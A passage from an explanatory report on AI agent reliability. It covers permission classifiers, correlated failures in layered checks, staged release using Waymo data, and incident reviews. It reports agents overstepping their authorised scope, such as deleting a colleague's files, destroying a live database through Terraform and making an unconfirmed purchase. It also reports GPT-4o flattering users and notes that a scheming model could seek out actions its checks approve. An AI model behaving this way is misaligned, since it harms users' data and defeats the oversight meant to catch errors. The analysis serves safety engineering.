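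The second stage nearly triples the misses, but it removes most of the false alarms. If an agent makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 actions, 10,000 actions will include ten such errors. The first stage alone would block about nine of them, along with 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would block about eight, along with 40 harmless actions. Users who saw 850 false alarms for every nine dangerous actions blocked would probably turn the check off.

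### When the check lacks the same information

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the permission checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, many with deliberately vague instructions. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete another person's files as well, and the check approves the deletion.

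The three checks approved 54, 93 and 80 per cent respectively of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model didn't reduce the misses in Codex or Qwen Code. It did in Claude Code, but only because that model refused to complete the second stage of the check, which Claude Code treats as a block.

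Adding one sentence about the permitted scope helped much more. On the same recorded actions, miss rates fell from 67–92 per cent to 8–26 per cent, and the checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence in their instructions, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

These miss rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. Yang and colleagues also took the added sentences from the answer key, whereas real users may forget to mention a restriction. But the experiment clearly shows how a missing fact can mislead both an agent and its check. Missing facts are the typical cause of mistakes with an extrinsic reason.

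Sometimes the missing information is in the computer rather than in the user's head. A command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project but delete source code in another, depending on a script that the command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *"Shall We Approve?"*, built a check called Caper that saves the state of an isolated environment before running each command in it. A language model then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result. If the model rejects the result, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

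Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 63 per cent of the dangerous tasks with Claude Code's own classifier and in 8 per cent with Caper, which blocked only 1 per cent of the harmless versions. Without the report of effects, the model that Caper uses as a judge allowed harm in 18 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 62 per cent of the harmless versions, because it couldn't distinguish the two kinds of task.

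On another set of 682 tasks, 20 per cent ended in harm with no check, compared with 7 per cent with Caper and 15 per cent with the best of the six existing systems. About two fifths of these tasks contained planted instructions, so the result doesn't reflect mistakes alone.

Caper can't undo an email or a payment, so it cuts off network access while it tries a command. Its method is also hard to apply to physical equipment, because a saved copy can't restore a burnt-out power line.

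### People as the check

The older approach is to ask a person to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are inattentive.

The company's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more approval requests.

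The testers had none of their own projects at stake, and the company had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier beats manual approval. But one would expect boredom to cause such a decline over a session, and the Uber operator who was looking at a phone shows that the problem also occurs outside software.

According to the published counts, adding a human check to the classifier would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them, leaving 110. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

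People may review actions better when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, although they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

Let p be the probability that an agent makes an error in one action, and let m be the share of errors that a check misses. If the agent and the check fail independently, an error gets through with probability p × m. For example, if the agent errs once in 1,000 actions and the check misses 10 per cent of errors, an error gets through once in 10,000 actions.

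Some causes defeat the agent and the check together, as a missing maintenance record might. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Let b be the share of the agent's errors that have such a cause. The check misses all of those and a fraction m of the rest, so the probability that an error gets through is

p(b + (1 − b)m)

If b is 30 per cent, this is 0.001 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 3.7 in 10,000, nearly four times as many as with independent failures. Extra checks that share the same weakness barely help:

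| Checks, each missing 10% of other errors | If all fail independently | If 30% of errors defeat every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.07 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 3.007 in 10,000 |

Adding more such checks can't bring the rate below p × b, which is 3 in 10,000 here. With three checks, an engineer who multiplied the failure rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of 300.

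Engineers can avoid this error for a single check by measuring its miss rate on mistakes the agent actually made, because that rate already includes the effect of shared causes. The 17 per cent figure for Claude Code comes from real actions, whereas Anthropic found that the same classifier missed only 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Shared causes may not explain the gap, since the two sets contain different kinds of action, but planted errors are still a poor way to estimate how many real ones a check will miss.

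These calculations assume that harmful actions are errors. A scheming model would look for harmful actions that the check approves, so b could approach 100 per cent regardless of earlier test results.

### Separately written programs

When separate teams write versions of the same program, a system can run the versions side by side and use the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 test of whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

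Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. Individually, 23 of the 27 programs gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

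About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one of the students who wrote the programs forgot the second possibility. The requirements were clear, but people who work separately can find the same things difficult.

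Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied only one application, and in their original conclusion they accepted that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though by a smaller margin than the theory of independent failures predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common shared fault was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

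Majority voting still removed many individual errors but left the shared ones, as the formula predicts. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. One bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. But the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because most of their members had the same fault.

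### Language models that make the same errors

A language model that checks another model's work may have learned the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas picking wrong answers at random would have produced 33 per cent agreement. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

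Voting among several models can be less accurate than using one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the models that were wrong tended to agree with one another.

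The results for computer code are a little better. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five solutions raised reliability from 88 to 91 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the gain that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently, and the proportion fell below 30 per cent when all the solutions came from the same model.

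It might seem enough to choose a checker from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. They measured how often two models both accepted a false statement. If each accepts a share q of false statements, and the correlation between their errors is r, that happens with probability

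q² + r × q(1 − q)

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false statements. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both will accept the same false statement 9.8 per cent of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent. Halving each model's error rate instead lowers it to 4.2 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues found those two correlations for pairs from the same model family and from different families, using one type of probe to read the models' verdicts. With that probe, the rate of shared error was 9.8 per cent within families and 8.9 per cent across them. With another type of probe, it was slightly higher across families. A more accurate checker was therefore a better choice than one that merely came from a different family.

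Most of these studies used questions with fixed answers, so they don't show how often two models would approve the same dangerous command. But they are strong evidence against multiplying two models' error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong.

### Safeguards that fail for different reasons

Reducing shared causes of error can prevent more harmful actions than improving a check. In the earlier example, lowering the check's own miss rate from 10 to 1 per cent would reduce harmful actions from 3.7 to 3.07 in 10,000. Lowering the proportion of errors with a shared cause from 30 to 3 per cent would reduce them to about 1.3 in 10,000.

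Knight and Leveson point out that designers of critical hardware look for ways several parts could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures. For the grid agent, a second language model that reads the same outdated schedule would add little protection. A temperature sensor on the line, connected to a switch that cuts the current when the line overheats, would work even if nobody had recorded the damage.

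Hard limits and narrow permissions help because they don't depend on anyone's judgement at the moment of action. If an agent's account can delete only its owner's files, the agent can't delete a colleague's, however badly it misreads the request. Claude Code has a weaker version of this. Its classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even at the user's request. This rule addresses the classifier's tendency to infer consent where there was none, but the classifier still has to recognise which actions the rule covers.

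A system can also respond to disagreement by moving to a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software in which two programs control the signals, which turn red if the programs disagree. Many software agents could do something similar by stopping to ask, or moving files to a holding area instead of deleting them. The grid has no such simple safe state, because switching off a line may overload neighbouring lines or cut power to a hospital.

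Even very different safeguards can depend on the same information. If the temperature limit and the agent's current limit both come from one database entry for the wrong type of cable, both will allow the line to burn out. Engineers therefore have to check where each safeguard gets its information, as well as how it works.

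## Releasing in stages, monitoring and undoing errors

Some errors get past tests and checks because nobody imagined them. Staged release limits the damage they do. A developer gives a new version to a small share of users, or uses it only where little can go wrong, and compares its results with the old version's. If the results are worse, the developer returns to the old version, finds and fixes the cause, and starts again with a small group. Otherwise, the developer widens the release and keeps measuring.

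### How many errors happen before a stop

The expected number of harmful events before a developer stops a faulty release is

error rate × uses per hour × hours needed to detect and undo the fault

Suppose a new version makes a harmful error once in 100,000 uses, people use the product a million times an hour, and the company needs six hours to notice the fault and restore the old version. The company should expect 60 harmful events if everyone has the new version, but only 0.6 if 1 per cent of users have it.

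| Share of users with the new version | Uses in six hours | Expected harmful events | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 1% | 60,000 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 10% | 600,000 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 100% | 6 million | 60 | Practically zero |

The last column uses the Poisson formula for rare, independent events, which gives a chance of e^(−0.6) of seeing no errors at the 1 per cent stage. A small stage exposes fewer people to errors but also provides less evidence, so a company that widens the release after six hours without seeing an error has learned very little. By the 3/n bound, it needs 300,000 uses without an error to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100,000, which takes 30 hours at the 1 per cent stage.

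The six hours would probably also differ between stages, because engineers often notice a fault only after several people have reported it. Suppose they need three reports to connect the events and then six hours to undo the release. At full release, the first three events take 18 minutes and another 60 follow during the six hours, for a total of 63. At the 1 per cent stage, the first three take 30 hours and only 0.6 more follow, for a total of 3.6. Engineers therefore take a hundred times longer to notice the fault at the 1 per cent stage, but it does about a seventeenth of the harm.

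Staged release works well against mistakes because their frequency doesn't depend on the stage of the release. If a fault causes one error in 100,000 uses among the first users, and those users are typical, it will probably cause errors at about the same rate among the rest. A misaligned system, however, might behave well until everyone relied on it.

### Driverless cars as a test of the method

Shah and colleagues cite self-driving cars as an example of staged deployment, and these cars have the best public safety record of any AI system that acts in the physical world. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to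 drive that far. Developers therefore could not establish the cars' reliability by test-driving alone before carrying the public, and had little choice but to keep learning on the road.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded city by city. Its driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a smaller scale, Austin in 2024. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The page compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

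| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |

With only three serious crashes, chance could have affected the result, but the reduction is still very large, plausibly between 85 and 99 per cent.

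The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid most intersection crashes but can do much less about being hit from behind.

### How Waymo made the comparison

Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate by dividing the number of crashes in police reports by the estimated miles people drove in the same counties. They counted only passenger vehicles and excluded freeways, which the comparison doesn't cover. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

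For Waymo's crashes, the researchers used the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These include small bumps that human drivers would never report. Human drivers also fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so the researchers raised the human injury figure to allow for this. They made no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes the human record look slightly better than it is. However, they count a serious injury only once they have the police report, so Waymo's total for serious injuries could still rise.

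The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. Its human benchmark is the average across all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right benchmark for judging whether roads have become safer, but it doesn't show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person.

### Objections to the comparison

The transport writer David Zipper collected the main criticisms in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026). He quotes the engineer Henry Liu, who had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of the cars' safety and thought it unfair to compare Waymo's driving, mostly on slow city streets, with human driving on all kinds of roads. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, pointed out that Waymo's remote staff help the cars in ways that outsiders can't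 measure.

The objection about roads is weak against Waymo's figures because the benchmark excludes freeways and is matched to the districts where the cars drive. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* concedes that the analyses would be more credible if someone other than Waymo had done them, but adds that Waymo publishes the data for anyone to use.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since done so, in a study reported in July 2026 that covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost exactly the company's own figure. For all crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, the reduction was 68 per cent. It ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35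 per cent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's cars had a crash rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers.

Waymo's record on deaths is harder to judge. When Zipper wrote, its cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though the company was not directly responsible for either. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated that Waymo's death rate was higher than the human one. But at the human rate there would be 1.6 deaths over that distance on average, and two crashes are too few to tell whether Waymo's rate is a sixth of the human rate or four times as high.

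Raifman's method also makes Waymo look worse by comparison because of how it counts deaths in crashes involving several cars. If seven cars collide and one person dies, the national figure spreads that death over the miles of all seven, while Waymo's figure counts the whole death against its one car. Waymo still accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. The engineer Philip Koopman thinks that will take about 2 billion miles.

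Koopman objected that Waymo updates its software often, so an average over years of driving can hide a dangerous new version. He suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after each major update. If they did this strictly, no version would have enough miles to prove much about serious crashes, so the public depends on Waymo to notice quickly when an update makes its cars worse.

### A fault that an update introduced

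Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses in September 2025. When a bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, other drivers must wait, because children may be crossing. In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was in the road.

Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) follows the loop almost step by step. The cars had long followed a rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, the software in some cars determined that they were blocking the school bus and should move on. Waymo had deployed this version broadly by mid-September. Its field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, though the company recognised its significance only later. In October, its engineers saw that such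 cases were increasing and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November.

The repair was finished eight weeks after the first known case. By then police had issued 12 citations, and nobody had been hurt. The error came from the combination of two reasonable rules, and testing either one alone would not have revealed it.

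Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo's software update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal board that investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, is examining further incidents from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after Waymo finished the update.

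Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but that could happen even if the fix had removed most of the danger. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the regulator had up to a year of later driving from which to collect incidents. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The later incidents show that the fix was incomplete, but outsiders can't tell how well it worked without knowing how many school buses the cars met in each period.

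### Stopping is easier than fixing

Waymo responded much faster to a flood. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it could not cross and slowed down but did not stop. The same day, the company stopped its whole fleet from driving in places or weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, lists this restriction as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles and says the final remedy is still in development. Waymo could restrict every car within hours because it owned them all and could narrow their operating limits without understanding the fault.

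Problems with closed freeway lanes have been harder to fix. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Passed ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to detect and handle closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into roadworks near San Francisco | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June |
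| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes eight times | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide |

The last three incidents came only three days after an update meant to reduce such incidents (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo then recalled the fleet again, 4,488 vehicles in all (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and was still working on a remedy when Claims Journal published *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and they don't affect the 95 per cent figure, which covers only crashes on surface streets.

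Unlike the human drivers they replace, Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a situation that causes one car to make a mistake can cause others to make it too, as the seven cars on 18 May illustrate. Shared software makes faults easier to notice, and one repair can reach every car, but a rare situation that affects many cars at once can cause many errors at once.

Some of that harm appears only at scale. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and jammed major intersections. A trial with a few cars could have revealed little during the same power cut, because a single stopped car would have been only a nuisance.

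The loop also depends on honest reports, because competitors and regulators can learn little from a failure that a company conceals. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The car then drove about 20 feet to the kerb with the woman pinned beneath it. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about what happened, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

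### Watching a language model in use

The developer of a language model has the same loop but gets weaker signals of error. A car's sensors detect a collision, but the developer usually gets no signal when a chatbot tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine.

Companies can log the time of each request, the model version, the length of the answer, any error messages and whether the user pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For an agent, they can also log every command, its result, any actions that a check blocked, and whether the user later undid the work. They can also keep conversation text, though privacy rules limit how long they keep it and who may read it.

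Engineers look for drift, a gradual or sudden change in these figures. If users rate 10,000 answers a day and normally dislike 2 per cent of them, there will be about 200 dislikes a day, and chance alone will typically move that total by about 14 in either direction. If the total jumps to 250, something has probably changed. But if the model starts giving a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 answers, this would add only one dislike every ten days on average, even if every user who saw such an answer disliked it.

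Errors that rare don't show up in an average, so engineers have to search for them. They can set an alarm for a particular event, such as an agent deleting files outside its project, or have another model read a sample of conversations and flag the worrying ones. For both methods, engineers need some idea of what to look for, and companies depend on complaints to find anything else.

After a serious error, engineers hold an incident review. They reconstruct the sequence of events from the logs, work out why the tests, checks and monitoring each missed the problem, and assign a named person to fix each gap. In a good review, they look beyond the last person who touched the system, because blaming that person leaves the gaps unfixed and discourages others from reporting errors.

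### The fault that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Users soon complained publicly. As a stopgap, the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and then restored the previous version, all within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

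OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people who had the old one. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off. OpenAI acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no evaluation that tracked it before release. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest miss was trusting its metrics over the testers. He has a good case, though it is easier to make now that everyone knows which vague doubt mattered.

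A larger trial would not have helped, because the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. More users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. The arithmetic of staged release holds only if somebody can recognise a harmful event when it occurs.

Under DeepMind's definition this was misalignment rather than a mistake, because the behaviour came from the model's training. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. The model wasn't hiding anything, however, and an ordinary rollback removed the problem. Among other changes, OpenAI promised to let more users test models and give direct feedback before release.

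### Three faults at once

Anthropic had a different difficulty in the summer of 2025, when users complained that its Claude models had become worse. Its engineers published their incident review, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, that September. The models themselves had not changed. Three separate bugs in the systems that run them had overlapped:

- From 5 August, some requests went to servers set up for a version of the model that accepts much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 per cent.
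- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made a model choose words that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer.
- Also from 25 August, a code change exposed a hidden fault in the software that prepares models for one type of chip, and the most likely next word sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates.

The first bug effectively had a small initial stage by accident, but Anthropic failed to learn from it. For over three weeks the bug affected fewer than one request in 100, and the company's evaluations didn't detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated error. Then an unrelated change exposed more requests to the bug. Each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked contradictory, and privacy controls kept engineers from reading the conversations where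 users had seen the problem. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared.

The company responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it now also runs continuously on the systems that serve real users. This was sensible because its earlier tests had examined only the model, while users also relied on the servers and routing.

### An agent that deleted the backups

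Rollback also requires an earlier state to return to. The Replit deletion was reversible because the platform had kept one. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, came closer to losing data permanently in early 2026.

By his own account, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website onto the same cloud account as his course platform. He managed the account with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a file listing what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates. When he supplied the missing file, Claude Code switched to it and used Terraform to destroy everything it listed, including the live course platform, with two and a half years of students' work. Deleting the database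 also deleted its automatic backups.

Amazon, the cloud provider, still had a copy that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored the data about a day later. He blamed himself for relying too much on the agent. Afterwards he added protection against deletion, kept backups outside Terraform's control and went back to running destructive commands himself.

Nothing suggests that the agent wanted to do damage, so this looks like a mistake in DeepMind's sense. The original backups were attached to the database, so they would have saved the data from a broken disk but not from a valid command to delete the database and everything attached to it.

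### What incident records leave out

Researchers could in principle use public collections of AI failures to see how much harm is unintentional. The AI Incident Database, which includes the Replit case, collects reports of harm from AI systems and relies heavily on news coverage. It covers deliberate fraud with faked voices as well as unintentional errors by cars and chatbots.

The share of each kind of incident in such a collection is a poor guide to its share in the world. Fraud victims usually know about the fraud and may go to the police, but a patient who gets slightly worse treatment because software misread a chart may never find out. Companies can also keep quiet about an agent that deleted their data, and the Replit and DataTalks.Club cases became public because the owners chose to describe them. Honest errors are therefore probably under-represented, though nobody knows by how much.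 Even accurate proportions would mostly reflect small harms, so they would be weak evidence about which kind of failure is more likely to cause a severe one.

The best existing record, NHTSA's collection of automated-vehicle crash reports, shows how much work a useful database takes. Companies have been required to file these reports since 2021. Before using them, the IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicates and then about a quarter of what remained, for instance because the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They estimated that a human driver would probably have reported only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes left to the police.

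Companies must also report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies with the mix among human drivers, but that method can't show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against using data collected for one purpose to support a stronger claim than the data justifies. Incident reporting for language models is much further behind. It has no common definition of the equivalent of a crash, and few companies publish how many actions their agents take, so a rise in reported incidents could mean that agents have got worse, that there are more of them, or that more people are reporting incidents.

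### Failures that leave a second chance

To estimate the harm before a stop, a developer has to multiply the expected number of events by the damage each one does. Staging reduces the number of events but not the damage from each. An expected 0.6 events is a trivial harm to accept for learning about an error that wastes an hour of a user's work, but for an error that could black out a country, it means a 45 per cent chance of at least one national blackout.

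The first failures therefore have to be survivable, so the method can't be used for harms too large to learn from. The developer also has to notice the failures soon enough to act. The operator of the grid agent could start with one small district to limit the effect of a power cut. But if the agent ran the lines slightly too hot, the cable insulation might deteriorate for years without setting off an alarm, and the operator might take the lack of alarms as a reason to give the agent more districts.

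Finally, somebody has to be able to undo the failure, or at least stop it from spreading. The operator can restore the agent's old software in minutes, but a replacement for a burnt-out transformer can take months to arrive. Before widening the release, the operator should check whether the grid would keep working if it lost all the equipment the agent might destroy before anyone stopped it.

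## Whether more capable systems make fewer mistakes

If mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, as Shah and colleagues argue, more capable systems should make fewer of them. But a system's error rate can fall while the total number of errors and the harm from each one rise. Expected harm depends on all three quantities:

expected harm = number of tasks × errors per task × average harm per error

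Suppose a company's agents handle 1,000 tasks a day and make a harmful error in 2 per cent of them. Two years later the company has better agents, gives them 50 times as much work and trusts them with more valuable transactions.

| | At first | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Errors per task | 2% | 0.2% |
| Errors per day | 20 | 100 |
| Average harm per error | $50 | $500 |
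| Expected harm per day | $1,000 | $50,000 |

The error rate has fallen by 90 per cent, but there are five times as many errors and 50 times as much harm in total. The change may still be worthwhile. The expected harm remains $1 per task, so a customer with one task is no worse off than before. If people used to do the other 49,000 tasks and made an error in 1 per cent of them, total errors have fallen from 510 a day to 100.

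Even the error rate per task can rise, because people give better agents longer tasks. If an agent makes a harmful error once in 1,000 steps, a 20-step task has about a 2 per cent chance of containing one. If its successor makes one in 5,000 steps, the chance falls to 0.4 per cent on the same task but is about 10 per cent on a task of 500 steps. The length of task that leading agents can finish has been doubling within months, so people now give them work that nobody would have given to their predecessors.

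The harm from each error tends to grow as systems gain autonomy, as Amodei and colleagues expected. OpenAI's Operator agent once made a purchase without getting the required confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident, among others, as a reason to measure more than average success. The paper also notes that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. If a company removes the reviewer, the same model will do more harm at the same error rate. Removing the reviewer becomes more tempting as models improve, because reviewers find less to correct.

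### Measuring reliability separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents become more reliable as they become more accurate. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, the sceptics who expect AI to spread like other technologies. The team borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or record |
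|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, and cost or time, across repeated runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Success with and without technical faults, changes to the format of tools and data, and rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual results, in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

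The preprint covers 14 models released over 18 months. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

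They ran each task five times under the same conditions, and also with five paraphrases of the instructions. In other runs, they injected technical faults with a probability of 20 per cent. For each task, outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four out of five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Over many runs, an agent that fails a random tenth of the time on every task would score 0.64, while one that always fails on the same tenth of the tasks would score 1. With only five runs per task, chance inflates the score, so even an agent that succeeded or failed at random half the time would average 0.2.

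The preprint's formula for outcome consistency wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results. Several readers noticed, and the study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, now uses a corrected formula. Outcome consistency for the 15 agents now ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, which replaces the range of 30 to 75 per cent that the researchers first announced.

The safety score uses the standard definition of risk as probability times severity:

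safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

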